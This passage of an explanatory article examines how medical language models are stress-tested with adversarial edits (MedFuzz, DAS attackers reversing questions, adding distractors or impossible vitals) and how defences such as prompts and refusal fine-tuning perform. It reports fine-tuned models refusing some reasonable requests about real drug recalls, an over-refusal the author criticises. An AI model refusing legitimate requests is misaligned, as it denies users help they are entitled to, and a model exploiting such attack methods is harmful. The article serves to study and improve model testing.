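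That may be a weakness in the models rather than a strength. The simulated patient revealed only what the simulated doctor asked about, so the summary could easily lack a finding from the vignette. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened. If the summary left out the reason for a blood test, the students were right to stop ordering it, and a model that still ordered it failed to respond to the change. MedPerturb has no reference answers, so it can't show which group was right.

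### Is the added detail really irrelevant?

The *MedFuzz* case with the strongest statistical result has a similar problem. A six-year-old African American boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. The right answer is sickle cell disease. The attacker added a low income, a belief in herbal remedies, parents from a region where HbC is common, and a sibling with alpha-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder. GPT-3.5 then switched its answer to HbC.

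The income and the remedies shouldn't matter, but the parents' origin is evidence, because a child whose parents come from a region where HbC is common is more likely to have inherited it. *MedFuzz* says that these details raise the chances of the wrong options, although its instructions to the attacker forbid details that do so.

The answer should still be sickle cell disease, because the blood cells are much stronger evidence. Write $S$ for sickle cell disease and $H$ for HbC. If the detail is independent of the other findings once the disease is known, then

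$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{findings, detail})}{P(H \mid \text{findings, detail})} = \frac{P(S \mid \text{findings})}{P(H \mid \text{findings})} \times \frac{P(\text{detail} \mid S)}{P(\text{detail} \mid H)}.$$

Suppose the findings make sickle cell disease 60 times as likely as HbC, and the parents' origin is three times as common among children with HbC as among those with sickle cell disease. The origin lowers the odds from 60 to 1 to 20 to 1, so a good model should become slightly less confident but keep its answer. If the findings had favoured sickle cell disease by only 2 to 1, the same detail would make HbC more likely, and the model should change its answer. Whether a detail can be added without changing the correct answer therefore depends on the rest of the case.

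Another *MedFuzz* case has a 59-year-old woman with bone pain from an overactive parathyroid gland. The attacker added smoking, drinking and a family history of sickle cell disease. The researchers discussed whether the family history counted as evidence and decided it should prompt a screening test, but not replace one. They don't discuss the smoking in the same way, though GPT-3.5's new answer mentioned cancer that had spread to the bone, and smoking raises the risk of some cancers that spread there.

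In a third case, the added details are much easier to dismiss as irrelevant. A homeless man has signs of Goodpasture syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the lungs and kidneys. After the attacker added a history of substance abuse and Native American descent, GPT-3.5 no longer included plasma exchange, a procedure that removes the harmful antibodies, in his treatment. *MedFuzz* set out to find this kind of error, but the p-value for this case was about 0.17, so chance could explain the change.

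Even silly details can be relevant. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) prompts a model to write distracting sentences that don't directly involve the patient, since details about the patient could interfere with the diagnosis. The rule is sensible, but some of the prompt's examples break it by describing the patient's jokes and zodiac sign. Another example mentions a staph infection in the father of a niece's classmate. That contact is remote, but doctors do ask about sick contacts, and a closer one could matter.

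The tests vary widely in who checked the added text.

| Test | Who made the changes | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| *MedFuzz* | GPT-4 | Doctors among the researchers reviewed 10 successful attacks that GPT-4 had ranked highest, and chose 4 |
| MedDistractQA | GPT-4o | The account of the method mentions no review by clinicians |
| MedPerturb | Llama 3 8B for gender and style, GPT-4 for format | The researchers first removed cases that involved sex-specific conditions or organs; the students answered the cases but did not rate the edits |

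In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had clinicians validate the irrelevant information they added to MedQA.

Validation works best before any model sees the questions, because reviewers who look only at successful attacks can't tell how many of the other edits were sound. Two clinicians could read each changed vignette without knowing which sentence was new, answer the question, and say how sure they are. If their answer changes, the tester should drop the case or correct the answer key. If they keep the answer but become less sure, the tester shouldn't penalize a model for doing the same.

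Tools that clean up the input also have to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. *EXCISE* (2026) is about finding and removing distracting sentences in medical questions. Removing the zodiac sign does no harm, but removing the family history of the boy with anaemia would take away a fact that his doctor needs.

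## How should a realistic robustness test be built?

Many robustness tests limit the edit distance between the original and changed text, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Software then searches the texts within that limit for one that makes the model fail. In their 2025 comment, Xian and colleagues object that these texts may not resemble real ones. They suggest starting from the errors that people expect in the task.

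For example, 586 different lower-case strings are one edit away from "amoxicillin". Most, like "amoxiqcillin", are strings that hardly anyone would type. Only ten come from dropping a letter, which is a much more natural slip.

The limit also excludes large but realistic errors. A doctor who pastes yesterday's plan into today's note may change hundreds of letters at once. Edit distance also doesn't measure meaning, since "now chest pain" is one edit from "no chest pain".

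Xian and colleagues also examined how developers tested over 50 biomedical models, including ones for images, and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. (The percentages fit a total of 51, which would make this 16 models.) The most common evidence of robustness, found for 33.3%, was a similar score on several datasets. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model can score similarly on two sets of tidy exam questions that contain no clinical typing errors. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from an outside site.

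### A specification for a pharmacy chatbot

Xian and colleagues call the list of situations that testers fix in advance a robustness specification. Their example is for a chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines and can prepare a medication request. It should cope with:

1. conversations of up to 12 turns about primary care medicines;
2. specialised vocabulary, including the products of the main drug companies;
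3. partly missing patient information (it may refuse if the patient won't supply enough);
4. drug combinations, recommended amounts and dose limits;
5. harmful interactions and the patient's history;
6. what is in stock and which provider the patient prefers;
7. limits on its authority (it refuses requests for prescription drugs);
8. paraphrases and typos;
9. off-topic requests and drugs that don't exist.

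Under points 3 and 7, a refusal can be the right response, which an exam score can't capture. Most of the other points only name a situation. "Typos", for example, doesn't specify how many to add, in which words, or what failure rate would be too high. Xian and colleagues expect testers to turn each point into a few quantitative tests, which is most of the work. The list also omits negated or contradictory statements, although a pharmacy chatbot will certainly get customers who write "I'm not on blood thinners" and later mention warfarin.

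### Attacks and rare disasters

A test limited to expected errors can miss deliberate falsification, because someone who wants a drug they shouldn't have will not restrict themselves to common typos. It can also miss rare fatal errors, because a realistic sample may contain none.

The second gap is partly a matter of sample size. If a model makes no mistakes in $n$ randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that fatal errors happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without one.

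Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, offer another defence of unrealistic tests. They rank data-entry typos and misinformed patients as the most plausible changes, information overload as less plausible, and logical puzzles as the least. One puzzle reverses a question to ask which treatment is *not* the best. They argue that a model that fails such puzzles hasn't understood the medicine, but a model could pick the right treatment in the original question and still mishandle the "not". Still, an unrealistic test can expose a weakness that a realistic sample is too small to catch.

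Xian and colleagues accept that the two approaches overlap and can coexist. A test should probably use two sets of cases and score them separately. A representative set can be used to estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use, and a stress set of attacks and rare, dangerous errors to check whether it fails at all. A single percentage covering both sets would depend mainly on how many attacks the tester included.

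### Choose the task, then count its errors

Suppose a hospital doctor asks the model whether a proposed antibiotic is safe for a patient, as in the pneumonia vignette. The harm to prevent is an allergic reaction. The model will read notes that doctors have typed, dictated or copied, and facts that patients recalled, so the tester needs error rates for each of these.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, 2026) checked the copied text in 173 notes by trainee doctors in an American intensive care unit. A reviewer compared it with orders, scans and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes and about three errors per note. According to one note, doctors were stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, when they had actually restarted it.

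Of the 521 errors, 61% were omissions, 28% conflicted with the record, and 11% were outdated. Most of the tests in earlier sections add or alter a statement, but the most common error here was leaving one out. Rates will differ elsewhere because the study covered one unit with very sick patients and used a single reviewer.

Copying is also common outside intensive care. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that the median share of repeated text in one centre's outpatient notes rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, 45.9% of duplicated text came from a different author. A realistic test should therefore sometimes repeat a false entry in several notes by different authors.

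Patients notice some of these mistakes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 21.1% of 22,889 patients who had read their notes reported finding one. This figure is only a rough guide, because about a fifth of the invited patients answered the survey and some may have been mistaken. *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* includes a real case of a wrongly negated finding: the notes recorded no rectal bleeding, although the patient had reported it.

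*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* counted 163 errors in 75 discharge summaries that doctors had already signed. Of these, 74 were deletions, and 49 affected clinical information such as a drug, a diagnosis or an examination finding. The software's raw output for the same summaries had 3,892 errors, so the right error rate for a test depends on whether the model receives the text before or after people correct it. Only 5 of the 3,892 errors involved words that sound identical, so Joshi's test, which uses homophones at rates of up to 30%, looks very unlike dictation.

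**Spelling.** *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text* sorted misspelled medical terms by type.

| Misspelling | Surgical pathology notes (48 errors) | Emergency and progress notes (211 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter left out | 52% | 49% |
| Letter added | 21% | 15% |
| Letters swapped | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong letter | 4% | 13% |
| Several or mixed | 6% | 4% |

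The keyboard errors that did the most damage in the 2021 test by Araujo and colleagues are wrong-letter typos, one of the rarer types here. A tester could sample typos in these proportions.

The number of typos depends on who is writing. *Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries* found a spelling mistake in about 31% of one set of queries and 12% of another. Patients also spell unfamiliar words by ear, and *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* gives "byopsi" and "methastasis" as examples. In the text messages between nurses and teenagers in *Texting Teens in Transition*, 37.5% of the typing errors put a wrong word into the sentence, sometimes because of autocorrect.

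Good data on how often drug names are confused is hard to find, and *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* notes that published reports are often anecdotal. In *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*, doctors testing three systems mixed up names that look or sound alike in 4 of 256 orders, which is too few errors to give a reliable rate.

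A hospital could estimate its own rate of drug name mix-ups from its ordering system. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* searched for orders that a doctor abandoned after an alert and replaced within five minutes with a similarly named drug for the same patient. Two clinicians then checked whether the first drug had any plausible use for that patient. This method finds only the mix-ups that doctors caught, so the total will be higher.

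**Memory.** In *Determinants of exit-knowledge of ambulatory patients on their dispensed medications*, 129 of 400 outpatients at an Ethiopian hospital could name the medicines they had just received, but 318 knew what they were for. Staff in *Exploring Medical Information Needs and Accessibility in Swedish Dental Care* describe patients who say they take no medicines and turn out to take seven. So some vignettes should say "a tablet for my blood pressure" instead of naming the drug, as an exam question would, and others should leave a drug out.

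### Simulated patients with poor memories

Using a second model to play the patient lets a test show whether the model being tested asks about the missing drug. A written vignette can't show this because it can't answer questions. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 320 simulated patients from real hospital records for *DischargeBench*, which tests how well models explain discharge instructions. Each patient has poor, partial or accurate recall of past illnesses, operations and medicines. The recall setting also determines whether the patient admits to not remembering something or guesses.

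Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients. They judged the portrayal right in at least 91% of their ratings for each trait, including recall. However, the main results compare personalities. GPT-5.5's patients scored 0.80 for understanding their instructions when neutral and 0.53 when distrustful.

The same design would suit the antibiotic task. The tester would run each case twice, once with a patient who remembers the penicillin reaction clearly and once with a patient who says "I think some tablet made me ill once". The tester would then count how often the model's questions uncover the allergy. Jang and colleagues excluded patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, so the people with the worst recall are probably missing from their set.

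### Write matched versions and let clinicians set the answer

Each vignette needs an unchanged version, a version with the error, and a version with a true statement that looks equally odd. The third version is used to count false alarms. For example, if the version with the error names the invented Kestrel–Odum syndrome, the third could name Kounis syndrome, which is real. The table gives two more invented pairs.

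| False or contradictory | True but odd |
|---|---|
| "Anaphylaxis to penicillin six years ago" and, later, "no drug allergies" | "Anaphylaxis to penicillin six years ago" and, later, "an allergist tested her last year and found that she now tolerates penicillins" |
| "Methotrexate 15 mg daily" for arthritis, where the dose should be weekly | Methotrexate in doses of several grams, with a rescue drug, for bone cancer |

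The first control is especially useful because it detects models that have learned to object whenever a penicillin reaction and a penicillin appear in the same record. Objecting is wrong in this case because the allergist's test explains the apparent conflict.

Removing a fact from a patient's record is harder than adding one, because the fact may appear in several places. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that 32% of the facts they mapped in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed their checks. If a tester deletes an allergy from the allergy list but overlooks it in an old discharge letter, the record contradicts itself, and the model should point out the contradiction.

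Next, the clinicians who check each version should describe the right behaviour in specific terms. "The reply must say that amoxicillin is unsafe because of the penicillin reaction" is much easier to score than "the reply must be safe". They should also work from the vignette itself and not from an existing summary, which may be inaccurate. Fox and colleagues used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found material discrepancies in every note.

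### Is the drop bigger than chance?

Suppose a model answers 340 of 400 cases correctly in their original form. After the tester changes the cases, the model gets 34 of those 340 wrong and 10 of the other 60 right.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 306 | 34 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 50 |

Accuracy falls from 85% (340 of 400) to 79% (316 of 400). The attack success rate is 10% (34 of 340).

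McNemar's test shows whether a drop like this could easily be luck. It ignores the 356 cases where the change made no difference to the score. If the change did no harm on balance, the other 44 should split about evenly between the two directions. Write $b$ for the answers that turned wrong and $c$ for those that turned right. Then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(34-10)^2}{34+10} = 13.1.$$

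By chance, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of at least 13.1 about 0.03% of the time. With small numbers, the exact form of the test is safer. It treats each of the 44 cases as a coin toss and gives a 0.04% probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 2.8 to 9.2 points, so the harm is real but its size is fairly uncertain.

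If a tester treated the 85% and 79% as results from two separate groups rather than the same 400 cases, the chance of a difference at least this large arising by luck would come out at about 3%. Pairing the results case by case gives much stronger evidence without requiring more cases.

The attack success rate also includes answers that would have changed anyway, so the tester should put the *original* cases to the model a second time. Suppose that 12 of the 340 right answers turn wrong on this repeat. Then 12 of the 34 failures would probably have happened anyway, and the rate due to the change is closer to 22 ÷ 340, or 6.5%. Random changes affect the accuracy drop much less, since on average they go in both directions equally. (The control versions in *MedFuzz* answer a slightly different question, whether the content of an added detail matters or only its presence.)

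Repeats can also mislead if the tester counts them as new cases. Fox and colleagues ran automatic judges three times over the same notes. When every run was counted separately, two of the judges seemed to flag faulty notes more often than sound ones, by 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors. With one majority verdict per note, the gap shrank to between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Similarly, if the 400 cases are 100 vignettes in four versions each, McNemar's test will overstate the evidence, and the tester should resample whole vignettes to get a valid confidence interval.

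### Weight the failures by harm

The error rates from clinics become useful again at this point. For each kind of error $k$, write $r_k$ for how often it occurs per 1,000 cases, $f_k$ for the share of those cases in which it makes the model fail, and $s_k$ for the harm of one failure. The expected harm is

$$H = \sum_k r_k \, f_k \, s_k.$$

With invented numbers:

| Error | Per 1,000 cases | Model fails | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
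|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in an ordinary word | 200 | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Out-of-date statement | 100 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Missing allergy | 5 | 40% | 100 | 200 |

Ten of the 14 failures come from out-of-date statements, but after weighting, the two allergy failures account for two thirds of the harm. Five allergy cases are too few to establish a failure rate of 40%, so the tester would also need far more of them than a random sample contains. The formula allows this oversampling because the true frequency enters separately through $r_k$.

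The weights are a value judgement, and someone who set the harm of a missed allergy at 20 would rank the errors differently. The tester should finalize the weights before seeing results and publish the unweighted figures too.

Graders also need written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the severity of clinical details without written rules, the models agreed only slightly more than chance (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models given a written rubric reached 0.66. The rubric may not explain the whole gain, because the two tests used different pairs of models and different details. But an outside clinician using the same rubric matched 9 of 12 grades exactly and was one grade off on the other three.

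### Can a model mark the answers?

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies, so testers often use another language model as a judge. Fox and colleagues tested such judges on notes written from medical consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a faulty one. The faulty note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202. The lead author works at Composo, a company that uses such judges, which if anything makes the unflattering result more credible.

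With both notes of a pair available, eight judge designs scored the faulty one lower for 79% to 94% of additions and alterations but for only 50% to 63% of omissions. A judge that guessed would do so half of the time. Telling a judge to look for missing information didn't help much. With that instruction, one design flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, up from 9.6%, but its false alarms on complete notes also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%.

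Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to check. They got better results by having the judge list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one. Both versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One found 36.9% of them, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes, and the other found 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. Neither could reliably catch a fact that had been deleted from its proper place but was still mentioned elsewhere in the note.

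This matters for robustness tests because many of the worst failures are omissions. A reply that fluently recommends amoxicillin and never mentions the allergy contains no odd sentence for the judge to notice. Unlike Fox and colleagues' judges, the tester already has the clinicians' written account of what the reply must contain, so the judge can answer a closed question such as "Does the reply say that amoxicillin is unsafe for her?"

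Clinicians should still mark a random sample to measure the judge's own errors. If the judge catches a share $s$ of real failures and raises false alarms on a share $a$ of good replies, and it flags a share $q$ overall, the true failure rate is roughly

$$t = \frac{q - a}{s - a}.$$

If a judge as weak as the better method above ($s = 0.369$, $a = 0.062$) flags 12% of replies, the estimated true rate is about 19%. Pan and colleagues apply this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to one of their own judges. It works only if $s$ and $a$ were measured on texts similar to those being judged. When Fox and colleagues moved their judges to notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds carried over.

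Physicians also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge's ratings can match theirs. In the study by Jang and colleagues, kappa for which topics a conversation had covered was 0.69 between two physicians and 0.60 between the judge and physicians. For whether a statement was clinically appropriate, it was 0.59 between the physicians and 0.41 between the judge and physicians. The judge's agreement was lower mainly because it flagged harm too often.

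### Tests that rewrite themselves

A fixed test loses value once its questions leak into training text. Pan and colleagues' answer is DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), a framework in which attacking models write new versions of the questions on every run. For the robustness part, the team took 100 MedQA questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacker then had up to five rounds and six tools:

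- replacing the right option with "None of the options are correct";
- turning the question around;
- adding more wrong options;
- adding irrelevant sentences;
- adding a cue that invites a known bias, such as an expert's opinion;
- giving the patient an impossible vital sign or test result.

The attacker could see the model's earlier answers and use them to choose its next tool. The median model lost 94% of its right answers, and the most robust, o4-mini, lost 69%. On 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a collection written by doctors with marking criteria, the six best models each failed more than 70% of the time under attack. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on 2026 models.

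The 94% figure is a poor guide to how often a model would fail in a clinic. The most effective tool, turning the question around, had an average success rate of 60%, but Pan and colleagues class it as implausible. As in *MedFuzz*, the attacker also had several tries at each question, so chance may explain some successes. A model should object to an impossible temperature, so those cases need a separate score.

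Pan and colleagues see signs of memorisation in the results, partly because the models ranked differently on MedQA and HealthBench. They could be right, but the rankings would also differ if some models were better at picking one of four options, as in MedQA, and others at advising a patient in free text, as in HealthBench.

Renewing the questions is still a good idea. Its main drawback is that scores become harder to compare from year to year, because a better score may only mean that the attacker produced easier questions. A tester could check for this by running one old model on every new set. If the old model's score drops by five points, the new set is probably about that much harder. Clinicians would also have to keep checking samples, since a framework that writes questions without human help can produce some with no right answer.

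### What EU and US rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people. It also requires measures against manipulation, such as inputs designed to cause a mistake. But the Act doesn't specify which misspellings the maker of a pharmacy chatbot should test or how many failures are too many. Xian and colleagues made this criticism in 2025, and they want specifications that researchers widely support.

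As of October 2026, that duty does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date probably applies to AI medical devices, because the Act's original scheme groups them with other regulated products. A chatbot that gives only general health information may not count as high-risk.

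US rules are less direct. Xian and colleagues point to HTI-1, a federal rule on health record software that concentrates on disclosing how predictive tools work and has no detailed robustness requirements. They also mention the Federal AI Risk Management Act, which was still a bill when they wrote. Software that counts as a medical device may need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pan and colleagues cite FDA guidance on AI in medical software, but it was a draft, and even final FDA guidance doesn't bind developers. These descriptions date from 2025, so developers should check the current texts.

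## Can models be made to resist false input without rejecting true input?

Making a model flag more statements as false is fairly easy. But most of its input is true, so even a slight tendency to flag true statements produces many false alarms.

Suppose 2% of the details in a hospital's notes are false. A model catches 80% of these and wrongly doubts 5% of the true ones. For every 1,000 details, this gives:

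| | Number | Model objects to |
|---|---|---|
| False details | 20 | 16 |
| True details | 980 | 49 |

Of the model's 65 objections, 16 are correct and 49 are false alarms, so a doctor who checks them all finds that only about one in four points to a real error. Catching all 20 false details instead of 16 would raise that share only slightly. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help much more, because it would leave about 10 false alarms and the same 16 correct objections.

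The same model's objections are far more often right where errors are common. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) describes staff who recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a drug for severe rheumatoid arthritis and Wilson's disease (a build-up of copper in the body). Few people are allergic to penicillamine, so many records of this allergy are probably wrong. If 800 of every 1,000 were wrong, the model would object to 640 of those and to only 10 of the 200 correct ones, so more than 98% of its objections would be justified. It therefore makes sense for models to question mainly the kinds of entry that are often wrong, or that would be dangerous if they were.

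Defences can act at four points, and none of them helps with everything.

| Defence | Typos and brand names | Negated findings and swapped drugs | False details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: correct spelling, standardise names | Removes many | No help, and may itself swap a drug | No help |
| Before the model: compare with the record | Little to add | Can catch a drug that doesn't fit the patient | Can catch those that another entry contradicts |
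| In the prompt: warnings and reminders | Little to add | Largely untested | Helps with invented terms, but may raise false alarms |
| In training: altered examples | Helps | Helps if the right answer changes in the examples | Teaches the model to object, perhaps too often |
| After the model: knowledge base | Little to add | Can catch a dangerous drug, but not an overlooked "no" | Can catch some invented names |
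| After the model: clinician | Little to add | Can compare the advice with the patient | Can ask the patient |

### Before the model: correcting the text

A spelling corrector can turn "amoxicilin" into "amoxicillin" before the model reads it. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) found only two papers that focused on this kind of correction, and noted that avoiding false corrections matters more than catching every typo.

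False alarms are hard to avoid because an unfamiliar drug name looks much like a misspelled one. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested detection programs on 1,922 names from nursing home records, none of which the programs had seen in training. A dictionary-based checker flagged 99.6% of the misspelled names, but about half of its flags were false. CharBERTDrug, a small language model trained for the task, caught 78% of the misspellings, and 37% of its flags were false. Every program wrongly flagged some real brand names, such as Veozah.

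Those figures make the programs look better than they are, because 40% of the names in the set were misspelled. If only 2% of unfamiliar names were misspelled and CharBERTDrug's error rates stayed the same, about 19 of every 20 flags would be false.

Silently correcting a suspected error is riskier than flagging it, because a false flag takes only a moment to check, while a wrong correction can change the drug. *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* (2018) describes software that lists likely misspellings of a word. Its list for diazepam includes "oxazepam", a different sedative. If a hospital used that list to clean its notes, a correct "oxazepam" would become "diazepam". Doctors often prefer oxazepam for patients with liver disease because diazepam can build up in their bodies. The correction would have falsified the note, and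 the model would have no access to the original word.

Sometimes a misspelled drug name is equally close to two drugs. The typo "quinidne" is one letter away from both quinidine, a heart drug, and quinine, a malaria drug. A safer tool would show the original word with both suggestions and leave the choice to someone who knows why the patient takes the drug.

The penicillamine mix-up shows that a search box can cause the same problem. Some systems classify penicillin as a drug group rather than a drug, so typing "penicill" into a drug-name search brings up only penicillamine. Names that start with the same letters add to the risk, and ECRI's *Call to action* reports that the names of high-alert drugs, for which errors are especially dangerous, can overlap by as many as 10 characters.

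Replacing every brand name with its generic name should remove the accuracy drop that Gallifant and colleagues measured, provided the mapping is correct. But ECRI warns that names can differ between computer systems, so a hospital would need to check the mapping for each system.

Neither method can restore a missing allergy or detect that "now chest pain" should read "no chest pain", but comparing statements with the rest of the record can sometimes do both. *Medication Error Detection Using Contextual Language Models* (2022) proposed a model that checks whether a prescription suits the patient's diagnoses and history. The alerts in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* use a simpler rule and flag a drug when the record contains no reason for it. The same idea could expose the penicillamine error. If a woman has a penicillamine allergy on file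 but has never had arthritis or Wilson's disease, the intended entry may have been penicillin.

Such checks need a very low false alarm rate. *Indication Alerts* puts wrong-drug errors at one or more per 1,000 prescriptions. At one per 1,000, the model in the first example would raise about 62 false alarms for each mix-up it caught.

The patient's record can also be wrong. According to NHS England, about 6% of people have a penicillin allergy label on their records, and up to 90–95% of these labels may be inaccurate. Ignoring the labels would still be unsafe, because penicillin could kill some of the people whose labels are accurate. When two entries disagree, the software should flag the conflict and keep both.

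### In the prompt: warnings and reminders

The one-line warning that Omar and colleagues tested was very general. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested two more specific instructions on models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked for a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The model should refuse, because the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 70B refused 21 times.

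Telling the models they were allowed to refuse raised refusals to 32 of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o. When the prompt also told them to recall how the brand and generic names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused and gave the right reason in 47 cases. Llama 3 70B refused 46 times and GPT-4o-mini 31. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, also refused much more often, but mostly without explaining what was wrong.

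The reminder works partly because it points to the fact that exposes the mistake. *When Helpfulness Backfires* acknowledges that this doesn't scale, because somebody has to know in advance which fact matters. It also reports no results for sound requests under these prompts, so their effect on false alarms is unknown. The cautionary prompts in *Cancer-Myth*, however, caused many false alarms.

A more general instruction would be to turn each assumption into a question and answer it first. For the invented syndrome, the model would first answer "Is there a disease called Kestrel–Odum syndrome?" *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives some reason to think this could help. It tested Minerva-7B, a small model, on 25 facts. The model got 18 wrong when the prompt assumed a falsehood, but only one to four wrong in each of four other phrasings, so it often had the knowledge it needed.

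Minerva-7B also correctly answered all 20 control prompts with true premises. This is encouraging, but with so few controls, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak checking of assumptions makes answers to general questions worse.

Some types of request may also undo a warning. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine task requests, such as "explain why" or "compare", suppress corrections that models could otherwise make. Its examples are not medical, but a hospital should probably test its warning on the tasks doctors give the model, such as drafting a discharge letter, as well as on direct questions.

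### In training: practice with altered text

Adversarial training means adding altered examples, with their correct answers, to the text a model learns from. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested this method on four small BERT-type models, which label text but don't converse. Before this training, changes to letters cut the models' scores by 21 points on average, and changes to words cut them by 18.9. After the models were trained on a mixture of original and altered text, their scores rose by 11.3 points on altered text and 2.4 points on original text.

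However, the altered test cases came from the same attack methods as the training examples, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of error. Some edits that were meant to preserve the meaning also changed it. One replaced "acute STEMI" (a type of heart attack) with "severe STEMI", but "acute" describes how suddenly an illness begins and "severe" how serious it is. After this edit, BioBERT no longer classified the statement as following from the preceding findings. That is arguably right, but Moradi and Samwald count it as an error. Training on such examples would teach a model to ignore real differences in meaning.

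Two of the attack methods also left "stop words" unchanged. Lists of these very common words usually include "no" and "not", so the models probably got little training on negation.

*NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) trains CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits an image, specifically for negation. Its benchmark, MedNeg-Bench, uses 6,965 chest X-ray studies and puts each question in two forms, such as "no cardiomegaly" (enlarged heart) and "normal heart size". A model that handles negation correctly should do equally well on both.

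For training, they built about a million pairs of images and captions. The false captions changed one thing about a finding: whether it was there, where it was, or how severe it was. They then looked for the layers of the model that handle negation:

1. Score the right caption ("no edema") and the wrong one ("severe edema") for the same X-ray.
2. Score the right caption again, but replace the model's internal state at one layer with its state from the wrong caption.
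3. Calculate how much of the gap between the two original scores disappears:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{replaced}}}{S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

If the scores are 0.30 for the right caption, 0.20 for the wrong one and 0.24 after the replacement, the effect is 0.6. The largest effects were in the first four layers. NAST changes layers with large effects more during training and other layers less, which should protect what the model already does well.

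| | Original CLIP | Ordinary further training | NAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between the two wordings on MedNeg-Bench (points) | 15.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Right caption chosen, negation test | 24.6% | 38.9% | 55.6% |
| Right caption chosen, captions without negation | 46.2% | 55.1% | 59.8% |

The last row, which checks for false alarms, shows that the model got better at recognising absent findings without getting worse at recognising present ones. But it still chose the wrong caption in 44% of the negation cases. The comparison with ordinary training is also not quite fair, because the ordinary version was trained without one of the two kinds of example. Abbasi and colleagues tested only CLIP-type models on chest X-rays, so it is unclear whether the method would help a chatbot that reads "no consolidation" in a typed note.

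*When Helpfulness Backfires* trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B to refuse illogical drug requests, using 300 examples that each paired a request with a good refusal written by a GPT model. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100% on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, and Llama's rose from 30% to 99%. Scores on ten general and medical tests hardly changed.

The researchers also wrote 20 reasonable requests to test whether the training had made the models refuse too much. Ten were about real drug safety recalls, five about real government announcements and five about hypothetical cancelled events. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of them and Llama with 12. *When Helpfulness Backfires* concludes that the training did not cause over-rejection, because the models explained that the requests they refused might be unrealistic.

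That conclusion seems too generous. Even if all five hypothetical requests were among Llama's eight refusals, the other three refusals concerned real events, and doubting a true statement is a false alarm even when the model explains its doubt politely. With only 20 cases, the rates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for Llama runs from about 19% to 64%), but even a 19% rate would give a doctor too many false alarms to handle if it carried over to patient details.

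The likely cause is that all 300 training examples called for a refusal, so a model that refused every similar request would have fitted them perfectly. Adding sound requests that look almost the same should help. One example is a request for a letter advising people to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic version because a factory has contaminated one batch of the brand-name drug.

### After the model: databases and doctors

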